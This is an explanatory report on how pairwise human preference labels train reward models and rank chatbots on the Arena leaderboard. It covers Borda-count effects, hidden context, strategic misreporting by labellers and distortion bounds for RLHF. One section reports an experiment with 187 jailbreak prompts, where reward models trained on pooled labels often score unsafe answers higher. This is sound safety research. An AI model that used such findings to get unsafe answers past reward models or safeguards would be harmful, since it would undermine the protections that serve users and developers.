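Labelling errors are easiest to identify when the question has a correct answer. If a labeller misses an arithmetic mistake in a chatbot's answer, the label is wrong and should be corrected. Developers can estimate how often labellers make errors by mixing in questions with known answers, ideally for each type of question. The entry test for HREF used pairs that were easy to tell apart, so it could exclude careless labellers without excluding people for unusual tastes. Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers on difficult pairs risks excluding people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

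When labellers disagree about length, format or tone, the safer default is to keep every label and record how divided they are. When a prompt is unclear, both answers may miss what the user meant, and the chatbot could ask for clarification instead. Reward models will not learn to favour clarifying questions if judges score them poorly. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to vague prompts out of 10, it gave an average of 8.5 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

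Refusals raise the question of who should decide what a good response is. Stiennon and colleagues could use their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, and tried to train their labellers to share it. They warned that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and recommended hiring labellers from the groups the model would affect.

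## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one reward model

Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers two tasks, so the labels in one part of the dataset mark the more helpful and honest reply, and those in the other mark the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts receives the conversation and the label, but no information about which task the worker was doing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affected a label but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the criterion for choosing a reply, the person who answered, and that person's mood, so it covers both individual variation and response noise.

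The function u(a, z) gives the utility of item a when the hidden context is z. Each comparison draws a z at random, and the answer favours the item with the higher utility for that z.

Their opening example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from richer families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college.

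Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it to maximise average utility. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the response that mentions the grant a reward 1.39 lower than the alternative.

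### The fit ranks items by Borda count

With only two items, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most people prefer, but with three or more it can also rank items against the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three items. Item A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Item B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from A. Item C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the item with the higher average. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first.

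| Pair | Actual choice rate | Rate implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

Every rate in the right-hand column is wrong, but each item's errors cancel when averaged. In both columns, A wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and B wins 65%. This average is called the item's Borda count, after the voting rule.

The cancellation is no accident. If R(a) rises slightly, the total loss changes at a rate proportional to

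Σ [σ(R(a) − R(c)) − p(a, c)]

where the sum runs over all other items c, and p(a, c) is the pooled choice rate for a over c. At the minimum this must be zero for every item, so the win rate that the fit predicts for an item, averaged over its opponents, equals its Borda count. Now take two items with R(a) > R(b). The fit gives a a better chance than b against every third item, and more than an even chance against b itself. Its average predicted win rate is therefore higher, and so is its Borda count. The scores and the Borda counts must put the items in the same order.

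The proof requires unlimited data, a separate score for every answer, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) relax the last condition to drawing both answers independently from the same distribution. The Borda count then gives more weight to comparisons with answers that appear more often. They trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

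An item's Borda count is also the average, across people, of the share of other items that each person ranks below it. Someone who desperately needs the grant information and someone who is mildly bored by it each contribute only a ranking, so the count doesn't reflect how strongly either of them feels. This is not always a fault, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to, and mention the old complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

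### When one score per item is faithful

A second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues uses a continuous range of items numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an item's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, a coin toss decides whether the utility is twice the number or zero, and the same toss applies to both items in a comparison. Item 0.9 is therefore worth 1.8 or 0, with an average of 0.9.

When the toss goes well, item 0.9 beats 90% of the items. When it goes badly, item 0.9 loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the rest, which counts as beating 10%, so its Borda count is 0.50. Item 0.79 beats 79% of the items after a good toss and 99% after a bad one, so its Borda count is 0.89. The fit therefore puts item 0.79 far above item 0.9, although its average utility is lower. Every item between 0.45 and 0.8 also scores higher than item 1, which has the highest average utility. A reward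 model trained on data like this gave scores that closely followed the Borda counts.

The problem arises because utilities vary more across hidden contexts for one kind of item than for the other. Each item's utility is its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks items by average utility if these deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every item, and a mild technical condition holds. This is true whether the deviations come from wavering or from lasting disagreement. Thurstone's Case V with uncorrelated impressions satisfies these requirements. The grant information violates the requirement of equal distributions, because people differ far more about the grant than about ordinary advice.

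A fit can also be faithful in the narrower sense of reproducing the pooled choice rates. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, this is possible exactly when each item can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of choosing a over b are h(a)/h(b). Items A, B and C don't meet this condition. The odds of A over B are 1.5 and the odds of B over C are 9, so the odds of A over C would have to be 13.5, which is a rate of 93%, but the actual rate is 60%. When the condition isn't met, the fit comes as close as it can to the actual rates, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often.

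Developers can construct comparisons that meet the requirement, for example by drawing every winning answer from a strong model and every losing answer independently from a weak one. The reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of producing it and the weak model's. This reward measures how the two models differ but reveals little about what any person wants.

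Reproducing the choice rates does not guarantee the right order by average utility either. In the grant example, the fit matches the only choice rate perfectly, and the ranking is still reversed. No algorithm can fix this using only the comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B's average utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any algorithm that uses only the comparisons must return the same ranking for both populations, so it is wrong for at least one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this impossibility result to people whose answers are noisy, for any continuous model of the noise.

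### The ranking depends on which answers people compare

Because a Borda count averages over opponents, the choice of opponents affects the ranking even with unlimited data. In the three-item example, B ranked above A because it won 90% of its comparisons with C. With the same preferences, A would rank first if C made up less than a quarter of the answers drawn for comparison.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then calculated Borda counts under different ways of sampling the options. The ranking could change in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of the questions where it changed, moving 23% of the sampling probability to other options was enough. These were fixed survey options with estimated utilities, so the figures may not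 carry over to chatbot answers.

A language model often produces many rewordings of the same reply. Each rewording counts as a separate answer against which the others are compared, so a reply that the model repeats has more influence on the Borda counts of all the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

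Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting changes the ranking rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it would come first whether or not C was common. Majority voting would not help poorer students, because a majority votes against the grant information.

Real reward models also break the condition that every item has its own score, because they calculate scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a linear reward fitted on fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. This failure requires a particular arrangement of features and comparisons, and the proof doesn't show how common that is in practice.

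### An incentive to misreport

Reward models inherit Borda count's vulnerability to tactical voting. Suppose five labellers compare every pair of three answers. Three labellers rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7, so the reward model scores A highest. If the two who favour B pretend to prefer C to A, A wins only 6 and the reward model scores B highest.

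*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists strategic reporting among the problems of fitting one reward to people who differ. A single crowdworker among thousands has little influence and usually no stake in the outcome. An organised group has a stronger incentive to report strategically if it cares how a chatbot handles a topic and can supply a large share of the comparisons on it.

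### Three reward models and 187 pairs of answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on Bai and colleagues' data by fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, into reward models. They trained one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both.

At first, the combined model could apply a different criterion to each kind of prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. So that the prompt would no longer indicate the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time.

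The test used 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving an answer it should refuse to give. Each prompt was paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. The helpfulness model scored the unsafe answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model matched workers' helpfulness labels about as often as chance (49.5%), compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one.

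An unsafe answer usually does what the user asked, so it wins on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness. The combined model has to resolve this conflict with no indication that the labels reflect two criteria. The researchers conclude that pooling conflicting objectives is one cause of vulnerability to jailbreaks. The experiment supports this for reward models when the criterion is hidden. However, the relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, where the criterion can be inferred from the prompt, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

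### A mean and a spread for every answer

Distributional preference learning, the method in the paper's title, replaces the single score with a distribution of utilities. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread s, and the loss when a labeller chooses a over b is

loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network supplying the means and spreads. A second, categorical version divides the utility scale into ten evenly spaced values and gives each answer a probability for every value, so the distribution can have two peaks.

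The spreads lead to a measure of how much of the variation in utility the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average squared spread)

With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined labels. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² for the combined labels correctly indicated more hidden context, although neither version had information about the two criteria. But an r² of 0.53 came from the combined labels in the normal version and from the harmlessness labels alone in the categorical version, so a developer with only one dataset could not tell from that value whether it mixed two objectives.

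The spreads can also make the reward more cautious. The researchers scored each answer by the utility it would exceed in 99% of hidden contexts, instead of by its mean. In the normal version, this score is μ − 2.33s. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The refusal gets the higher cautious score, −0.66 compared with −1.33, despite its lower mean.

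| Reward model trained on combined labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Matched helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious score, both versions did worse than the standard model. With it, the categorical version scored the unsafe answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness.

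The cautious score suits the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a seriously harmful answer should lose however helpful it is, but it works badly for the grant example. With the utilities given earlier, the grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 4.4, so the normal version gives it a cautious score of about −9, even though nobody loses more than 1 unit. A categorical model would give it a score near −1, which is still below the alternative's score of 0. A developer who used the cautious score to prevent jailbreaks could therefore also remove information that a minority badly needs.

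### Ambiguous answers and divided people

A wide spread, like those in Thurstone's surveys and in Zhang and colleagues' model, could mean that people disagree about an answer or that everyone is unsure of it, and it is impossible to tell which from anonymous labels. Saravanan and colleagues add a third possibility, that some people have no preference and choose only because the interface forces them to. A pooled rate of 58% for A could come from 16% of people who always choose A and 84% who choose at random. Depending on the case, the appropriate response is to average out the noise, adapt the chatbot to different users, or ask people what they meant.

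The loss also assumes that the utilities of the two answers vary independently. But when the hidden context is a person or a criterion, it applies to both answers, as when a worker judges both on harmlessness. In the coin-toss example, item 0.9 beats item 0.85 after a good toss and ties with it after a bad one, so it is chosen 75% of the time. Independent draws from the true distributions would give 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues' later model partly addresses this by allowing the two utilities to be correlated.

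Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. As with Ana's utilities, the comparisons do not determine the zero point or the scale. This does not affect which of two answers has the higher cautious score. However, people only compare answers to the same prompt, so every prompt can have its own zero point and scale. The r² measure pools answers to different prompts, so it depends partly on quantities that the labels do not determine. Each prompt also has very little data. Two answers supply one choice rate, from which the model must estimate a gap and two spreads, so it must rely heavily on similar answers to other prompts.

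Fang and colleagues trained ordinary mean-and-spread models on four datasets, and the models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. In their example from HelpSteer2, the means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the spread added little information beyond the mean. To fix this, they also ask whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. An answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has a spread equal to half the distance between the bars. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the spread is about twice the distance between the bars.

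With these extra labels, one model trained on MultiPref went from 73% to between 78% and 82% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned about good answers. Each label was also based on a single score, which doesn't measure how far people disagree.

### Training one chatbot for several types of user

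Shirali and colleagues ask what a single chatbot should maximise if its users fall into types with different utilities. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each type's utilities, so a rule such as "help the worst-off type" has no definite answer. The researchers show that only a weighted average of the types' utilities gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those zero points, and they weight people equally. Averaging utilities estimated from comparisons assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy.

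In their example, three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Because the Borda counts are nearly equal, the fitted rewards are too, and training on them would leave all three lengths about equally common. If training instead maximised average utility, with λ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a short summary would become 28 times as likely as a medium one. Methods that train the language model directly on comparisons have the same problem, because they raise the probabilities of answers in Borda order.

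A developer can recover the average utility gap by having one person of each type label every pair and using only the unanimous labels. All three types choose the short summary over the medium one 6.9% of the time, and all three choose the medium one 2.5% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is the sum of the three types' utility gaps (−1, 3 and −1). Dividing by three gives the average. In general, the log-odds among unanimous labels equal the sum of the types' utility gaps, so the developer can fit a model to those labels and divide by the number of types to get the right averages.

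This filter keeps fewer than one comparison in ten here. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the chatbot directly and finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. In their test with three simulated types, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They relabelled each pair until the types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of discarding comparisons. Fitting a separate reward to each type and then averaging the rewards would use all the labels, but it requires more training and still depends on knowing who belongs to which type.

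### More detail about the answers

A larger reward model may not cope better with disagreement, even if it represents each answer in more detail. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The second comes from pooled preferences that no single score per answer can match, and it tends to grow, because a more detailed representation exposes more conflicting comparisons.

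Their example is the cycle from the first section (A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one). If A and C have the same representation, the model has to predict 50% for that pair. It also predicts 50% for both pairs involving B, because the preferences for A over B and for B over C cancel out. Separate scores for all three answers fit no better, so the total loss is the same. Distinguishing A from C only moves the loss from the first part to the second.

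In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, an unrestricted final layer can discard the extra ones, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase must come from how the model was fitted, such as limited data or imperfect training. Developers may see the same increase, since their data and training are also limited. But when the prompt gives no clue about which criterion a worker used, a richer representation of the two replies does not reveal it. Recording the criterion with the label would provide that information.

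## Public votes that rank chatbots

Pairwise comparisons can also rank finished chatbots, with each model as an item. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LM Arena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations cannot affect the choice.

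In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise comparisons because they could not expect so many people to follow one grading standard. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes on 50 models from 90,000 users. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this is fewer than three votes per user. Arena's main text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 422 models by 18 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Arena also sells evaluations, with revenue running at $100 million a year according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

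Visitors bring their own questions, so the hidden context of a vote includes the question as well as the person. Chiang and colleagues had a language model compare answers from GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2 to 30 questions from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that different pairs of models almost never answer the same question in a set of 128,287 such votes. A model's win rate therefore combines differences between people, differences between questions and chance in each vote.

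### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model with one score per chatbot. It reports the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In November 2026 the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,526 points, the second 1,521 and the tenth 1,498. If we leave out ties, a five-point lead means winning 50.7% of votes, and a 28-point lead means winning 54%.

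Some pairs of models meet more often than others, partly because Arena shows new and leading models more. The fit therefore gives less weight to each vote on a pair that appears often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scores as unbiased however the site samples the models, which is true in the sense that showing a pair more often does not give it more influence on the scores. But the fit still ranks models by Borda count, so a model's place can depend on which rivals are on the list.

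Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the fit now has an extra term for each bias:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + position bias + same-company bias)

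where s is a model's score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for the ranking, can include other features in the same way, and Arena uses this to produce a leaderboard that controls for style. Correcting for style is harder to justify than correcting for position, because some people really do want lists and headings.

Arena removes the votes of people with statistically unusual voting patterns because it considers such votes arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues tested an early filter that compared each visitor's votes with past votes on the same pairs. They chose 25 visitors who had typed nonsense or kept repeating themselves, and 25 ordinary ones. At its stricter setting, the filter flagged 14 people, 13 of them from the first group. Such a filter could also remove people with unusual tastes, as could screening labellers for agreement.

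To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check and judge samples of 160 comparisons. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. One of the two models, GPT-4-Turbo, usually won, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors chose it 81% of the time and one expert chose it 89% of the time. Two people who chose at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, and the visitors and this expert agreed 73% of the time. The other three agreement rates between visitors and experts were 5 to 12 points above chance. The votes are therefore weak evidence about any single answer, but millions of them can still rank models by how often they win.

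### How the winner can be worse on average

Even a perfect count of honest votes can favour the model that gives people less. Suppose 70% of people prefer model A to model B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 4 units. With β = 1, people in the larger group vote for A 73.1% of the time, and people in the smaller group vote for A 1.8% of the time. A's share of the vote is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

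and A's average utility, compared with B's, is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

A therefore wins with 51.7% of the vote, although B's average utility is 0.5 higher. On Arena's scale, A would lead by about 12 points, more than the gap between first and third place in November 2026.

The cause is the curve of the logistic function, which flattens as the gap grows.

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the preferred model | Points above 50% | Points per unit of utility |
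|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48.2 | 12.1 |

A gap of 1 raises a person's chance of choosing the model they prefer 23.1 points above 50%. A gap of 4 raises it 48.2 points, only about twice as far, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The 70% majority therefore adds 0.7 × 23.1 = 16.2 points to A's share, and the 30% minority subtracts 0.3 × 48.2 = 14.5.

If the curve were a straight line, the model with the higher average utility would always win. The curve is nearly straight around zero, so that model would also win in this example if voters were noisier. With β = 0.1, A would receive 48.8% of the vote and lose, whereas with no noise it would receive 70%.

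Collecting single votes from more people does not help, because it only makes the estimate of A's 51.7% more precise. As a remedy, Aiyer and Shao study having the same person vote repeatedly on the same question.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this problem can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every item and assume that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. Someone with the largest possible gap, 1, then chooses the better item 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. For any one population, they calculate the ratio

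best possible average utility / average utility of what the method chooses

with unlimited data. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible.

If each person answers just one comparison and there are many items, no method can guarantee a distortion below

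(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which the best item is impossible to find. In one example, β = 5 and a long list of items contains one special item. About 20% of people value the special item at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When the special item is compared with another, people in the minority choose it 99.3% of the time and people in the majority choose it 37.8% of the time, which makes the pooled rate 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, because each person values those items equally, so a method can find the special item only by luck. The special item has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. Shrinking both the majority's preference and the minority's size brings the ratio as close to 2.53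 as we like.

The formula measures how much the logistic curve bends by dividing its slope at zero by its average slope between 0 and β. A weak preference falls on the steep part of the curve, so it affects the vote more, relative to its size, than a strong one does.

The 70/30 example fits this framework if we divide its utilities by 4 and set β to 4, which leaves every vote unchanged. If each person gets no utility from the model they like less, the average utilities are 0.175 for A and 0.30 for B. Choosing A then gives a ratio of 1.71, which is below the bound of 2.07 for β = 4.

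When each person answers two or more comparisons, a method might find the special item from patterns within one person's answers. The bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses an item that loses to every other item, including RLHF and a newer alternative, Nash learning from human feedback.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning uses the pooled choice rates to set up a game between two copies of the language model, rather than to give each answer a score. Each copy gives each answer with some probability, and its payoff is how often people prefer its answer minus how often they prefer the other copy's. The goal of training is an equilibrium, where neither copy can improve its payoff by changing its probabilities. Because the two copies are in the same position, the resulting model wins at least half the time against any other model that the rules of the game allow.

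If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In the two-to-one cycle from the first section, it is to give each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

The researchers compare the methods with and without a limit on how far the trained model can depart from the starting model. They use a fixed limit but prove that the usual penalty is equivalent. With β = 5, the distortions are as follows.

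| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning gives the best possible guarantee in both settings because its model must win at least half the time when compared directly with the best allowed model. Without a limit, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda count, which compares two answers through their results against all the others. The bend in the curve can therefore distort the comparison twice, which is why the upper bound of 6.42 is the square of 2.53.

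With a limit, RLHF can fail badly when the answers in the comparisons differ from those the starting model gives. Suppose β = 5 and there are three answers, A, B and C. Of every 100 people, 97 value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the other three value B at 1 and A and C at 0. The average utility is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B, and people would choose A over B 71% of the time.

Now suppose C appears in the data 150 times as often as A or B. Almost everything the reward model learns about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, where B wins 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, so it scores B above A. This does no harm if the trained model can give C, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never gives C, the limit keeps C rare, and training favors B over A even though B has less than a sixth of A's average utility.

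The researchers leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons use answers drawn from the starting model, which is a common way to collect them. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit in some cases, even for a fixed β.

### What a worst case leaves open

Distortion measures how a method performs on the worst population the assumptions allow, so it does not predict what the method will lose on ordinary data. Real preferences may rarely line up so that a small group's strong wishes exactly cancel a large group's weak ones. A method with a better guarantee also doesn't always give a better result. In the 70/30 example, Nash learning and RLHF both choose A.

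The ratio also depends on the zero point of the utilities, which comparisons do not determine. If every item were worth 1 more to everyone in the population with the special item, nobody would vote differently, but the averages would rise to 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.11. The loss per person would still be 0.12 units.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* applies its results to Arena because the leaderboard uses the same fit as a reward model. For large β, the top-ranked model could give the average visitor only about 1/β as much value as another model. The paper raises particular concern about Arena showing new and highly ranked models more often, since unusual ways of pairing items produce the unlimited losses. Arena's reweighting should remove much of this risk by making pairs count equally, but it cannot supply votes on pairs that were never compared. Whether the current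 leader is worse on average than its rivals depends on how strongly people prefer one model to another, which single votes do not record.

### Differences that voters miss

So far, each voter has known which answer they prefer, apart from some noise. But one of two fluent answers may contain a false claim that takes ten minutes to check, and few visitors will check it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by giving every comparison its own level of attention, β:

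log-odds of choosing A = η + β × gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of P(A over B) to P(B over A). The gap is the difference in value a person would see after considering everything relevant, and η covers influences such as the order or format of the answers.

With η = 0, people vote for A 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and β = 1, and also when the gap is 2 and β = 0.1. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". In the second, people are missing an important difference between the answers. Such misses matter most for safety, because a subtly harmful answer may look as good as a safe one.

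Low attention also makes votes much less informative, and with zero attention no number of votes can show which answer is better. When β × gap is small, the number of votes needed grows as 1/(β × gap)², so halving attention quadruples it. In the example, it takes at least 81 votes to reduce the chance of picking the wrong answer to 5%.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when everyone has the same preferences. In an example from Xing, three answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

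### Cycles in Arena votes

Uneven attention can leave a pattern in the votes that analysts can test for. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around any loop of items. In the example they are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.0. This sum is the cyclic part of the votes, and it can be nonzero even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Here A beats both B and C, but no single set of scores could produce majorities of these sizes.

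Xing looked for cyclic patterns in 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. After removing ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Chance also produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley-Terry model held exactly. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these datasets, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

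The effect is small. After allowing for chance, Xing estimates that even the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. This is roughly the loss from predicting 50% when the true rate is 52%. An error of two percentage points on a pair is still larger than the top model's 0.7-point lead over the second in November 2026. But a model's rank depends on its average result against many opponents, and errors on individual pairs can partly cancel out, so the finding doesn't show that the order at the top is wrong.

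The evidence also depends on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06. If pairs with few votes are also included, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Xing suggests that ties dilute the pattern because they carry little information.

Even if the cycles are real, limited attention may not be the cause. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and questions can also produce cycles. The rates in the earlier example from Siththaranjan and colleagues were 60%, 60% and 90%, almost the same as Xing's, but they came entirely from people wanting different things. Xing found the largest excess on coding questions, where the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected by chance. This fits the attention explanation, since code is hard to check, but with so few votes the result could easily be chance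 (p = 0.088). There was no excess on mathematical questions, which fits the explanation poorly, because mathematical answers are often hard to check too.

Votes can be free of cycles even when voters overlook what matters. If voters always give a bonus to models that sound confident, the fit adds that bonus to those models' scores, and the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop.

An older experiment that Xing reanalysed gives better evidence that people differ in how well they see the same gap. In 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, 25 people tried to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the size of every gap. By Xing's estimates, the most sensitive person would choose correctly about 94% of the time when the gap was one step, and the least sensitive only 61% of the time. People also answered faster when the gap was larger, averaging 1.4 seconds for the largest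 gaps and 2.2 seconds for ties. Xing therefore recommends recording response times, because they contain information about the size of a gap that is missing from a single vote. This may work less well for chatbot answers, because a visitor who overlooks a false claim may vote quickly and confidently.

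## Labelling designs that separate noise from disagreement

Besides recording each choice, a developer can measure response times, ask the same person again, add a "no preference" button, or show three answers instead of two. All four help explain why labels conflict, but they differ considerably in cost and in how much the analyst has to assume.

### What a forced choice leaves open

An even split between answers A and B may arise because people waver, hold fixed but opposing preferences, or have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues describe these cases with three quantities, coding a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. The average answer, μ, gives the direction of the overall preference. The variance between individual people's average answers, τ, measures lasting disagreement. α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

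If people without a preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose, the pooled choice rate for A is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous forced choices therefore determine μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that they determine nothing else, because every combination that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produces exactly the same labels.

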